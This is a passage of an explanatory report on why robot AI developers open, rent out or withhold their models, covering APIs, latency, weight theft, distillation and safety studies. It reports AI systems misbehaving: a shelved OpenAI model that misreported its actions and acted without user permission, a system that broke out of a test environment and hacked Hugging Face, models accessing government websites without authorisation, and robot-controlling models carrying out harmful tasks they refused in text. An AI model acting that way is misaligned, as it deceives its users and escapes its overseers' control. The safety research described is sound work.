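The company has given no clear reason for the change. It says customers might want a service because, even with a good model, they need computers, training software and a way to process recordings. It also says it can quickly replace the model behind the API, so customers get its latest work. These reasons for offering an API don't explain why nobody can download π0.6, because a company can sell a service and publish the weights too, as Runway does with Praxis-1.

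Money is the most likely explanation, because a rival could host freely licensed weights and undercut the new service. Partners currently pay Physical Intelligence nothing for the API, according to Leo Su, a robotics newsletter writer cited by Understanding Robots. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $1 billion from investors at a valuation of about $20 billion. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the API had increased investors' interest. Investors paying that much for a company without revenue presumably want it to own models that its rivals can't download.

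Generalist has been under similar pressure for longer because it has never relied on free weights to attract users. It raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*).

Withholding a model's weights doesn't keep its training method secret. The Chinese company Dexmal runs a rival service that lets customers upload recordings, train a model and run it from the cloud. Li Yuan, who praises the service highly, describes its three kinds of training. Customers can start with ordinary demonstrations. When the robot goes wrong, a person can take over and record the correction. For repeated failures, Dexmal offers RECAP, in which a second model scores each moment of a recording so that the main model can learn which actions helped. Physical Intelligence published RECAP with π\*0.6, so a competitor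 could sell the technique without having the weights.

### What a partner's recordings add

A company that puts its weights online learns little from most of the people who download them. Hosting the model lets the company see incoming requests, and partners can send it recordings of their robots succeeding and failing. Two of Physical Intelligence's partners have published figures on the value of such recordings.

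In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) posted accounts by Weave Robotics, whose robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders. Weave compared two versions of π0.6 that it had fine-tuned for its laundry work. Physical Intelligence had also included Weave's recordings in the pre-training of one version. Pre-training is the long first stage in which the model learns from many robots and tasks.

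Weave found that with that version, a robot missed its grip at least twice in a row 42 percent less often per load of laundry. Weave's remote staff also had to step in half as often.

The comparison gives partners a reason to work closely with the developer. Weave could have fine-tuned a downloaded model by itself, but not repeated the pre-training, because Physical Intelligence holds the other recordings and the computers needed to process them. The comparison may also help explain why the newer weights are private. If Physical Intelligence published a model that had learned from Weave's laundry, a rival laundry company would get some of the benefit for free, and Weave might stop sending recordings.

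Ultra also reported gains. With π0.6, its robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy and had a higher success rate than with π0.5. Adding Ultra's recordings to pre-training raised the number of items packed per hour. When a robot gets stuck, a staff member takes over remotely, and the recording becomes training data for the next model.

These results call for some caution because Weave and Ultra wrote their own accounts, Physical Intelligence published them, and all three companies benefit if the partnership looks successful. Ultra gives margins of error for its charts, but Weave doesn't say how many loads it counted. Its 42 percent drop would be strong evidence over hundreds of loads but could easily be luck over five.

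Understanding Robots suggests that combining many partners' experience might produce a better model for everyone, a possible "data moat" that competitors would find hard to match. The figures don't test this claim. Weave's laundry recordings would have to help another company's robot, such as one that packs boxes, but the February results show only that each company's recordings improved that company's own work. If the gains stay that narrow, a developer with fifty partners would have fifty good specialist models, and a competitor could take over one trade at a time.

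Robot recordings may also become less scarce. Generalist pre-trains on recordings of people, and Perceptron found that general video could replace most of the robot data in its tests. But Generalist has also used robots. Elite Robots (2026), a Chinese maker of robot arms that work beside people, says it supported Generalist's data collection and testing on its machines. Partners can also supply information that a large video collection lacks, such as which jobs people want done and where a robot's first attempt goes wrong.

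The need for data from users doesn't by itself justify a waiting list, because it can also be a reason to admit everyone. Dream Labs says robotics has been stuck because nobody buys a robot until it is useful, and it can't become useful until enough people have used it to produce data. Its answer is to let anyone connect a cheap robot, hoping that each one in use will supply recordings. Physical Intelligence makes a similar case for wide use, saying it can only understand the range of robot tasks by making its models available for them. Both companies have a good reason to prefer an API to a download, but limiting the number of users needs another explanation, such as a shortage of computers and staff, or a wish to keep competitors out.

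### Delay

Keeping the model on a distant server protects the weights but makes the robot slower to react. If new commands take half a second to arrive, a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres in the meantime, far enough to hit a glass. With a delay of a tenth of a second, it travels 5 centimetres.

The robot doesn't have to stand still while it waits. Li Yuan describes research by Physical Intelligence in which the model computes the next movements while the robot is still carrying out the last ones. Take a robot that receives 50 commands at a time, enough for one second:

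- After 0.3 seconds, the robot sends a new picture to the server.
- The reply takes 0.2 seconds. Meanwhile the arm carries out ten more of the old commands.
- When the new commands arrive, the software skips the first ten, which cover time that has already passed, and joins the rest smoothly to the current movement.

The arm stops only if the reply takes more than 0.7 seconds, because then the old commands run out.

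This hides the delay but doesn't remove it. If someone moves the cup just after the robot has sent its picture, the arm keeps heading for the old position until the server has responded to a later picture. That hardly matters when folding a towel, but a robot working next to people needs separate onboard safety software that reacts without contacting the server. Dexmal's service has a local program that carries out the movements and retries failed requests.

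An unsteady connection can be worse than a slow one, because engineers can plan for a constant delay of 0.2 seconds but not for one that occasionally jumps to two seconds. Sunday Robotics had this problem with home Wi-Fi. But Physical Intelligence had early users on the cloud from Japan to Switzerland, so the problem depends a lot on the place and the task.

Running everything on the robot has drawbacks too. Li Yuan points out that a larger model needs more computing power, which drains the battery, produces heat and makes the robot more expensive. A server in the customer's building is a possible compromise. It doesn't rely on the internet and can be much bigger than a computer inside a robot, but it puts the weights on the customer's premises.

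Delay may also help to explain why Google offers its planner through an API but not its VLA. A planner sends out a new step every few seconds, so a short wait does little harm, whereas a VLA has to supply commands continuously. Hansen and Xu stress that even for the planner, Google built in a streaming connection so that the robot doesn't pause between steps.

### Theft and imitation

Anyone who has the computer that runs a model may be able to copy the model. The developer can encrypt the stored weights, but the processor needs them decrypted to run the model. Someone who owns the machine can take it apart, watch its memory and keep trying for months. Understanding Robots warns that a robot maker that runs another company's model might steal the weights easily.

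A thief could fit π0.7's main model on a cheap memory stick. Its roughly 4.9 billion parameters take up a little under 10 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes for each. The thief would not get future versions or the training recordings, but could run and fine-tune the stolen model indefinitely.

This is a good reason to be choosy about who gets an on-device model. A company that has signed an agreement and wants the next version has a reason not to leak the current one, and a leak is easier to trace when there are only a few recipients. Google's testers also probably have a weaker model than its best, since Parada calls the on-device VLA the most efficient one and the main VLA the most advanced. Physical Intelligence and Generalist both ask applicants whether they need to run the model locally, which suggests that they expect to make exceptions to cloud access for some customers.

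A cloud service keeps the model's weights private but still exposes its outputs. A customer could save every picture the robot sends, together with the commands that come back, and train another model to produce the same commands. This form of distillation doesn't require access to the weights. A robot that sends a request every half second would produce 57,600 such pairs in an eight-hour day. Many would be nearly identical, so they would be less useful than the same number of varied examples. But the customer could collect them during the robot's ordinary work, whereas recording demonstrations means paying someone to steer the robot.

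How much a competitor could copy by training on a model's answers is uncertain. The answers cover only the situations the robot has been in. A customer who has fine-tuned a model to put cups on shelves could probably train a cheaper model to do the same job, but the copy wouldn't learn to fold shirts. To copy the original's general abilities, a competitor would need to send it pictures of many tasks, and probably of many robots. That is easier with a public API without fine-tuning, like the one for Dream-1, than with a service that gives each customer a specialized model.

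A developer can limit the number of requests, look for accounts with a suspicious range of tasks, and forbid imitation of its model in the contract. It can also use a waiting list to check applicants before letting them in. These measures don't stop a patient customer from imitating the model by using the service normally and keeping the records.

An API also exposes a company to comparison. In 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an article based on interviews with people in the Chinese robotics industry, a researcher says he wants to train Physical Intelligence's model and his own on the same recordings and see how much they differ. With an API, any robot maker can run that test on its own robot, and may then use the result to demand a lower price. The article lists both the comparison and the bargaining among the reasons Chinese developers hesitate to offer their own APIs. Being able to test a model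 also helps buyers, who otherwise have little more than videos to judge it by.

### What customers object to

Many of the people quoted in that article expect robot makers to try the Pi API but are less sure that these companies will depend on it. An engineer called Gashero objects most strongly to uploading data. He says a robot company's recordings, failed attempts and working procedures are often its most valuable property and could leak. If Physical Intelligence trains its general model on them, the robot company has helped build a product that also serves its competitors. He thinks the strongest robot companies will be the least willing to share their data.

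Weave's results are a developer's best reply to this. Weave shared its recordings, and its own robots improved more than they could have through fine-tuning alone. But Gashero could accept those figures and still object, since a rival could rent the improved model the next day. A contract that kept one customer's recordings out of pre-training would protect them, but the customer would give up the improvement that Weave found. Smaller companies with little data of their own will probably trade it for a better model more readily than a company that has spent years collecting data.

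A company that has built its product around a hosted model is also vulnerable if the price rises or the service closes. It would keep its recordings, which are fairly easy to take elsewhere if they are in a common format. Dexmal, for example, accepts the LeRobot format. The company could return to the free π0.5, but it would lose the fine-tuned model on the developer's servers and have to pay for training again. Weave and Ultra both found π0.5 worse than its successor.

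Customers also have to cope with models that change. Physical Intelligence presents fast updates as an advantage, and Ultra says that each new generation has worked noticeably better. But a model that is better on average can still make a new mistake at one workstation. A factory that has tested a robot with one version will want to keep that version until it has tested the next, and to go back if something breaks. If a robot fails after an update, people interviewed for 钛媒体 want the supplier to help check the new version, restore the old one and pay compensation. They don't think logs and test reports are enough.

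Some customers can't use a public cloud service. According to the same article, many factories, shops and government bodies in China must keep their data on site, so they need a private copy of the model, which is the arrangement that makes theft easiest. Google's on-device model meets this need for the few companies Google admits. The American companies Physical Intelligence and Generalist ask about local use on their waiting lists, so they know about the demand. For other customers who need a private copy, an open model is currently the simpler option.

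The price may also deter customers. Jiabin, an entrepreneur in Singapore who works on robot applications, expects manufacturers to pay for tests but to find a permanent fee too expensive, especially in China, where a robot often replaces fairly cheap labour. At Dream Labs' starting price of $3 an hour, a robot working two eight-hour shifts would cost $48 a day, on top of the cost of the machine, the network and the people who help it when it gets stuck. Dexmal defends its service on productivity, saying that robots using it load more than 1,200 parcels an hour in a logistics job, with over 99 percent success. If independent tests confirmed such figures, the fee would be easy to justify.

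Some companies pay for robot software. Skild AI, another robot AI start-up, said in September that its sales were running at more than $100 million a year, according to Dina. Physical Intelligence does not yet know whether early users of its Pi API will still want it once the company starts charging.

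## Why do some keep the model for their own robots?

Figure, Tesla and 1X each build a humanoid robot and the AI model that controls it, and they offer the model only as part of the robot. Figure says it does this because one company has to develop both. The arrangement also lets a company keep its recordings and all the profit on each robot, but outsiders have little besides company videos to judge the model by. A developer can also keep a model in the laboratory, as Google did with RT-2, or license it to one large buyer, as the start-up Covariant did with Amazon.

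### RT-2 stayed at Google

Google announced RT-2 in July 2023 and published a paper and videos, but not the weights. Understanding AI compares the announcement to the arrival of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI turned into its first commercial product by selling API access. Google didn't sell access to RT-2, so outsiders could read how it worked but couldn't try it.

Few of them could have run the model anyway, because it was too big for a robot's own computer. Google ran it in a data centre and sent the commands to its robots over the network. The model had learned how to move from data that Google's own robots collected in three test kitchens the company built for that purpose.

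It was also clumsy. In one trial the gripper picked up a strawberry, lurched back and forth for several seconds and only just got it into the right container. Karol Hausman, a member of the team, was thrilled when the robot carried a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, who was not in the robot data, but he later called the result a "pretty pathetic demonstration". All this suggests Google gave up little by keeping the weights, but it doesn't establish why the company kept them.

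The method spread beyond Google. Hausman thought the work would never succeed as "priority number 20" in a larger organisation, so he and four other members of the RT-2 team left to found Physical Intelligence with two people from elsewhere. Other companies adopted Google's approach, and academic researchers released OpenVLA in 2024 as an open alternative to closed models such as RT-2. Google has since become a little more open and lets selected partners use its newer VLAs.

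### Designing the robot and the model together

OpenAI's models handled vision and speech for Figure's robots until February 2025, when Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, ended the partnership. "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware," he said, according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI partnership* (2025). He also argued that language models had become a smaller problem than controlling a robot at high speed.

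Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* illustrates what he meant. Helix 02, released in January 2026, has three parts that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction. The next sets a target for every joint in the body, from the legs to the fingers, 200 times a second. The fastest keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. It is a small network trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

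Figure's model depends on sensors that few other robots have. The company's current robot, Figure 03, has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. When the robot reaches for a pill and its hand blocks the view from its head, the palm camera can still see the pill. Figure was able to add that camera and train the model to use it. A developer that only rents out a model has to work with whatever cameras its customers have fitted.

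Faults are also easier to trace when one company makes both the robot and the model. If a robot starts dropping plates after an update, and its hand and model come from different suppliers, each can blame the other, and neither may have all the recordings. Figure has the recordings, the model and the motor logs, so it can decide whether to retrain the model or change the fingertips, then apply the fix to every robot. The customer also knows whom to complain to.

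The robots also supply training data. A Russian news article, *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*, reports that Figure uses its own robots to train Helix and studies records of their daily operation to find hardware and software faults. By the end of June 2026, Figure had about 740 robots running. Because the robots' bodies are so similar, their recordings are easy to combine.

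This argument for bundling may be getting weaker, because Figure now collects a lot of its data from people, which a company can do without selling robots. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 homes, and reported that robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. In August 2026 Figure launched Index, a platform that pays people to wear sensors while they work, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the following year.

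Money also affects the decision. In May 2026 Adcock said Figure would soon lease its robot to households for around $600 a month. Dream Labs charges from $3 an hour for its model alone. At that rate a customer would spend $600 in 200 hours and still need a robot. Figure would keep the whole fee, but it would also have to build and repair the robot and pay for all the research. It has committed $3.5 billion to computing for AI after raising about $1.9 billion from investors. Figure has to recover that cost from its own robots, while a company that rents out its model can spread it across many robot makers.

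In June 2025 Tesla sued a former engineer on Optimus, its humanoid robot, and a company called Proception over trade secrets. Tesla's lawyers accused the engineer of a "calculated effort to exploit Tesla's investments, insights, and intellectual property" (Fortune, 2025). These are one side's claims, but they give an idea of what Tesla thinks it could lose. In September 2026 Figure had most of its outdated Figure 02 robots melted down at a Finnish steel mill to keep their design details secret. Both companies also have to worry that someone will copy the model's weights from a robot.

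Tesla hasn't begun delivering Optimus to customers and aims to start by the end of 2027, according to Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*. For now, hardly anyone outside the company can use Optimus's model, even inside a robot, so it is closer to RT-2 than to a product.

1X, a Norwegian-American company, designed its humanoid NEO for private homes. It began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can let a 1X employee control it remotely, and the company can train the model on the recording. This lets 1X sell NEO before the model can do every chore. A robot maker that only licensed the model would have to hire its own remote operators.

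### What everyone else loses

Other robot makers can't build on Helix. Understanding Robots argues that this kind of integration can make a successful company richer but slows the industry down, because each newcomer has to develop everything itself. As evidence, it cites the G1, a cheap humanoid that researchers could modify. After Unitree began selling it in 2024, many more groups could afford to work on humanoid software, and new methods followed quickly. A strong model that any robot maker could use might speed up hardware development in the same way.

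Other robot makers probably lose less from Figure's decision than the comparison suggests. A warehouse arm has no legs and no cameras in its palms, so its maker would have to retrain much of Helix 02 before it was useful. Robot makers can also use models that developers share, such as π0.5 and Praxis-1. They would lose more if every leading developer kept its model for its own robots, as Figure does.

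The lack of outside testing is harder to make up for. In November 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said at a conference that many humanoid demonstrations were staged and used preprogrammed movements. He said that if someone told a robot to pick up an apple and then moved the table, the robot would fail. On 23 November Adcock replied with a 41-second video in which a Figure 03 picks up an apple, puts it back and finds it again after a person has moved the table.

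The video addresses Musk's example but little else. Playtech's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk* points out that one company video isn't independent verification. Adcock called the performance "zero shot", meaning only that Figure had not trained the robot for that particular scene, though it may have trained with many other apples and tables.

Tesla has given people reason to doubt its demonstrations. At an event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while remote operators controlled some of what they did. Tesla didn't explain this during the presentation, according to Dir.bg. Musk now says a proper demonstration of Optimus could come within a month or two, but outsiders will again have to judge it from what Tesla shows them.

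Figure has published better evidence than the apple video. In September 2026 it tested a newer version, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robots had never visited. The robots had to make beds, fold towels and put away toys, and they succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent. Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* reports that an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, and that a version without pre-training on the Index recordings succeeded in 9 percent of attempts.

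The reported number is fairly believable, because a company that wanted only to impress would probably not publish 183 failures. Still, Figure chose the homes and tasks and reported the results itself. Adcock (2026) also posted four hours of video from the homes, or about 34 seconds per attempt. That is very quick for making a bed, so the video probably leaves out some attempts or is sped up. By contrast, anyone can test π0.5, as Xiaomi did.

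Customers can provide some of the missing evidence, because they see the robots on ordinary days. BMW has confirmed that Figure 02 robots helped to build more than 30,000 cars over ten months by positioning sheet-metal parts for welding, according to Genbeta. In June 2026 BMW announced a project in which Figure 03 sorts jumbled components into the order needed for assembly. BMW's account is stronger evidence than a video, because BMW has a production line to keep running. But the welding job is the same every time, so it provides little evidence about how the robot would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. If Figure leases robots to households, people will be able to test how they handle changes, such as a moved table.

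### Amazon's licence for Covariant's models

Covariant makes AI for warehouse robots. According to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, the company's RFM-1 model lets a robot follow text or image commands and can also answer questions. In August 2024 Amazon announced a non-exclusive licence to Covariant's robot models. It planned to use them to help its own warehouse robots learn more general skills. The companies did not disclose the price.

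Amazon's licence was non-exclusive, so its terms left Covariant free to sell the same model to others. But Amazon also hired three of Covariant's founders, Peter Chen, Pieter Abbeel and Rocky Duan, and GeekWire reported that about a quarter of the staff would go with them. Michel (2024), in *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant*, reports that Covariant carried on under new leaders, Ted Stinson and Tianhao Zhang.

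The people Amazon hired from Covariant may have been worth as much to it as the model weights. They were among those who knew best how to retrain the models for new grippers, products and jobs, so Amazon can now adapt the models to its own warehouses without waiting for a supplier. Covariant's other customers could still license RFM-1, but they depended on a smaller company to improve it.

A whistleblower later told regulators that the deal was in effect an acquisition, arranged to avoid antitrust laws that authorities would have used to block it. This account comes from WJCW's *Whistleblower* (2025), a short summary of reporting by The Washington Post. Amazon says Covariant remained free to make other deals, and both claims can be true. Knowing whether Covariant went on to train better models and sell them to Amazon's competitors would help show whether the licence was really non-exclusive.

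### What one injury could cost

A badly folded towel harms nobody, which is partly why Figure can publish 183 failures and still present the test as a success. If a robot with the maker's name on it injured someone, people would share the video, and few viewers would know how many hours other robots had worked without hurting anyone. There would also be good reason for alarm, because every robot in the fleet runs the same model and might make the same mistake. A customer or regulator might well stop all of them until the company had found the cause.

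On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits for Cruise's driverless cars. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the United States, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

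Several things besides the collision contributed to Cruise's failure. The department also accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and General Motors later blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition. The row over the video probably did as much damage as the collision. Humanoid makers could easily end up in a similar row, because a company that keeps the model, the robot and the logs to itself may hold the only full record of an accident. If people suspect it of leaving something out, it has no independent tests to cite.

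Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, says the company ignored this kind of risk. He sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that Figure had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The complaint describes impact tests in which the Figure 02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports. It also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics & Automation News gives the size of the gash as three-quarters of an inch, but Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* gives it as a quarter of an inch.

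Gruendel also says that he presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, and that Figure "gutted" it in the same month it closed a large funding round. He believes this could have misled the investors. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will disprove his claims in court. The press reports date from the days after the filing and include no ruling.

Publishing Helix's weights would not have settled the argument about force, because how hard a robot hits depends on the mass and speed of its arm and on the limits its maker sets for the motors. To measure that force, an outside laboratory would need the robot itself and a dummy fitted with sensors. Figure could allow this test while keeping the model secret, and a good result would be more convincing than its own assurances. Figure 03 has foam and soft textiles to reduce the risk of pinching, but padding alone doesn't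 establish how hard the arm can hit.

Fear of bad publicity is a plausible reason for a company to keep its model to itself, though no company discussed here has said it is the reason. If a stranger downloaded Helix, removed the speed limits and hurt someone with a home-made robot, news reports would probably still mention Figure. Figure avoids that risk by selling only complete robots, but it takes on more of the blame when one of them goes wrong.

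### Why investors pay for demonstrations

Investors have not insisted that outsiders be able to test a model. Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* gives the terms of a round that Figure raised in September 2025, before it had delivered many robots. Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit moves goods in warehouses and factories, went public in November 2026 through a merger that valued it at about $2.5 billion. Gonzales reports in *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* that its robots had worked for more than 65,000 hours and moved over 100,000 containers at a single site.

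The two valuations are more than a year apart and come from different kinds of deal, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Investors in Figure were presumably betting on a robot that could eventually do almost any job, and that is easier to imagine from a video of a humanoid emptying a dishwasher than from a count of containers. A model that nobody else can use could also bring larger profits if that bet succeeds.

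Giving people access to a model could weaken the impression its videos make. In the video released with Helix 02, a robot carries out 61 actions in a kitchen over four minutes without help. A customer with the same model would soon find out how often it failed partway through such a task, and a rival could publish the comparison. Besides watching public videos, investors can ask for private demonstrations and internal test results before they invest, which is why Gruendel's claim about the safety plan would be serious if true.

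Longer demonstrations are more convincing. In May 2026 Figure streamed a robot sorting parcels live for eight hours without a cut, according to Dir.bg. A failure is much harder to hide in eight hours of live video than in 41 seconds. But Figure chose the task itself, and sorting parcels is far more predictable than tidying a house.

### Withholding a model for safety

Figure has defended its approach on engineering grounds rather than by claiming that Helix is too dangerous to share. Such a claim would be hard to reconcile with sending the model into 30 homes. But the company could reasonably argue that Helix is safe only on Figure's robots, with the company's limits on force and its staff watching.

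A team led from the University of Zurich withheld the full source code of Swift, an AI system that won races against three champion drone pilots in 2022, because of possible misuse. An army, for example, could use a fast drone that flies itself. The team did publish the method and an outline of the algorithm in 2023, and a skilled group could write its own code from these, so it is unclear how much the precaution achieved. Swift was also built only to fly one kind of drone around a known course, and nobody could have used it to run a household robot.

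OpenAI was more specific about the faults when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a general AI model, in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission.

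OpenAI also had its reputation to think about. One of its systems had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's computers, and its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Florida was asking a court to stop the company from developing new models without extra safeguards. Releasing a model with known faults would have been hard to defend at that moment, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI was worried about harm and how much about its reputation. But OpenAI named the faults, so people can look for them in the next model it releases.

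A household robot with these faults might report that it had turned off the stove when it hadn't, or throw away papers nobody had asked it to touch. Figure's 56 percent success rate for Helix 2.5 measures only whether the robot finished the task, so a robot could score well and still do either.

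## What harm could a release do, and how much does open access add?

Publishing the weights of today's robot models probably adds little to what a malicious person can already do, because someone with a remote control or a drone can act more reliably than the models. It adds more to the risk of accidents, since anyone can run a robot on downloaded weights without the safety software that should go with them. The risk of hacking and spying depends mostly on how well the robot's maker has secured the machine.

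*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of robots into physical, informational, economic and social ones. The economic and social risks, such as lost jobs and emotional dependence on machines, would come from millions of robots in use, so no single release has much effect on them. A developer's decision about one model has more effect on the physical and informational risks, which include accidents, deliberate injury, hacking and surveillance.

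### Accidents

Fine-tuning a downloaded VLA on recordings of successful handovers teaches it how to pass an object to a person, but doesn't teach it to avoid dangerous handovers, such as passing a knife to a baby.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the open model π0. They fine-tuned it on harmless tasks only and ran it on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in laboratories. They paired each harmless instruction with a dangerous one that required almost the same movement, such as putting something into a power socket instead of a safe slot. They used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, and a person watched every trial with an emergency stop at hand.

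The robot completed the dangerous tasks in 39.6 percent of 500 trials, compared with 46.0 percent for the harmless ones. It completed the handover to the baby in 82 percent of trials, compared with 89 percent for the harmless version. Four different VLAs showed the same pattern in simulation, where fine-tuning raised the success rates for both dangerous and harmless tasks.

A clumsy robot can also look safer than it is. In the simulated tests, π0 completed 33 percent of the dangerous tasks but reached the point where harm was imminent in 61 percent. It often then fumbled the object or missed the target. A better model would make these mistakes less often, so a robot might cause more accidents after an upgrade.

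Some accidents happen without a dangerous instruction. In one example from *RedVLA* (2026), a robot told to open a middle drawer pushed against the open drawer below it with more than 100 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram load. Another robot, told to turn on the stove and put a coffee pot on it, put a book on the lit burner. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes VLAs that carried on with a task when they should have stopped, or did something else unsafe, such as dropping the bottle they were holding.

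Large general-purpose models have a similar weakness when they control a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five harmful tasks, most of which sounded ordinary. One was "put the can on the burner", where the can held compressed air. When a user named the objects and asked for written instructions, the models refused 73 percent of the time. When six of the models controlled a real two-armed robot by setting the position of its grippers, they refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. Three of them also controlled it by setting the angle of each joint, and refused in 41 percent of 252 trials.

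The models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 cases when planning in text, but never when controlling a robot. Missing information doesn't explain the drop, because the team gave them the same list of objects in simulation as in the written tests. On the real robot, models went ahead with the burner task in 174 runs and didn't mention pressure, explosion or fire in any of them.

The study used only one wording for each task, and a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the action. But all seven models have private weights, and that had not made them cautious.

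Hardware is the main limit on accidents. A robot needs enough force, speed or heat to hurt someone, and a person has to be within reach. Kowal (2026) reports in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* that a humanoid giving a martial-arts display in China accidentally kicked a child, though the incident ended well. Keeping the audience further away would have prevented the kick, whatever software the robot was running. Accidents will probably become more common as strong robots move into places where nobody can keep people at a distance. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of rising injuries in industry after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

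Open weights add to this risk by letting people skip the other safeguards. Google DeepMind advises users of its on-device VLA to add an embodied reasoning model that checks whether actions make sense, a low-level controller that limits force and avoids collisions, and hardware with its own safety functions. Google can ask its trusted testers to do this and drop those who don't, but Physical Intelligence can't cut off someone who has already downloaded π0. Skipping these safeguards on a small desktop arm risks little more than a broken cup, but doing so on a full-size humanoid could badly hurt someone.

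### Deliberate injury and weapons

Someone who wants a robot to hurt a person needs a suitable machine and a model that will accept the instruction and is capable enough to carry it out. Restricting access can affect whether the model accepts the instruction, because a developer that hosts a model can keep improving its refusals.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a hospital room and sent each one 270 harmful instructions, such as pushing a patient out of bed or ignoring an emergency alarm. On average, the models gave an unethical response 54.4 percent of the time. The median rate was 23.7 percent for closed models and 72.8 percent for open-weight models.

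This is some of the best evidence for restriction, but openness doesn't explain the whole gap. The open models included some very small and old ones, down to 0.6 billion parameters, and the safer open models differed from the others mainly in size and release date. The test also covered only the plan. The researchers assumed the robot would carry out each command correctly, which real robots often don't.

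Refusals also do little to stop a determined person. Perlo and colleagues cite several studies in which people defeated the safeguards of robots controlled by language models. Some models also fail to refuse when nobody tries to defeat their safeguards. The one openly violent task in the test by Sun and colleagues was to stab a baby doll. Across six models with gripper control, the model controlling the real robot refused in 70 of 118 trials. Two of OpenAI's models never refused, although one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused every written request about the doll.

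The robot's lack of skill is a stronger barrier to misuse. A VLA that drops a mug half the time would be unreliable in a weapon, and the people most interested in weapons already have better ones. According to Perlo and colleagues, militaries have already used AI-controlled drones designed to kill, though fully autonomous military robots are not yet in wide use. Several robot makers have pledged not to arm general-purpose robots, but the pledge doesn't bind their customers.

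Criminals also use drones. Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report on unmanned systems on 8 December 2025 (summarised in Riehle, 2026, *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*). The report describes drone pilots who sell their services online, according to the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*. Criminals who can hire a drone pilot have little reason to train a humanoid robot.

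### Intruders

An intruder usually takes over someone else's robot through a fault in the ordinary software around the model. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid. Both gave him control of the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker. He had confirmed the faults on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also got one hijacked G1 to attack another automatically, though he tried this only with two robots in the same room.

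Neither attack required a copy of an AI model. The main requirements were Laflamme's expertise and, for one attack, being near the robot. Once a researcher publishes an attack, others need less expertise to repeat it.

Robot security varies a lot between makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, finds serious flaws across Unitree's whole range, including one in an older robot dog that let outsiders watch through its camera without logging in. It also reports significant flaws in a robot that armed forces use for guarding and reconnaissance. Researchers have studied security less than collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety.

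The danger to most households is small for now, according to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), which also covers a flaw that let strangers control other people's robot vacuums. A hijacked vacuum can't do much damage, and few homes have a humanoid robot.

Open weights add more risk when many robots run the same model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a flaw in a widely used open model can cause failures in many products at once. An attacker could study the published weights to find such a flaw, then use it against every robot built on them. However, customers of a popular closed model also share its flaws, and its servers are an attractive target because an attacker who broke into them could send commands to every robot connected to the API.

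### Cameras and microphones

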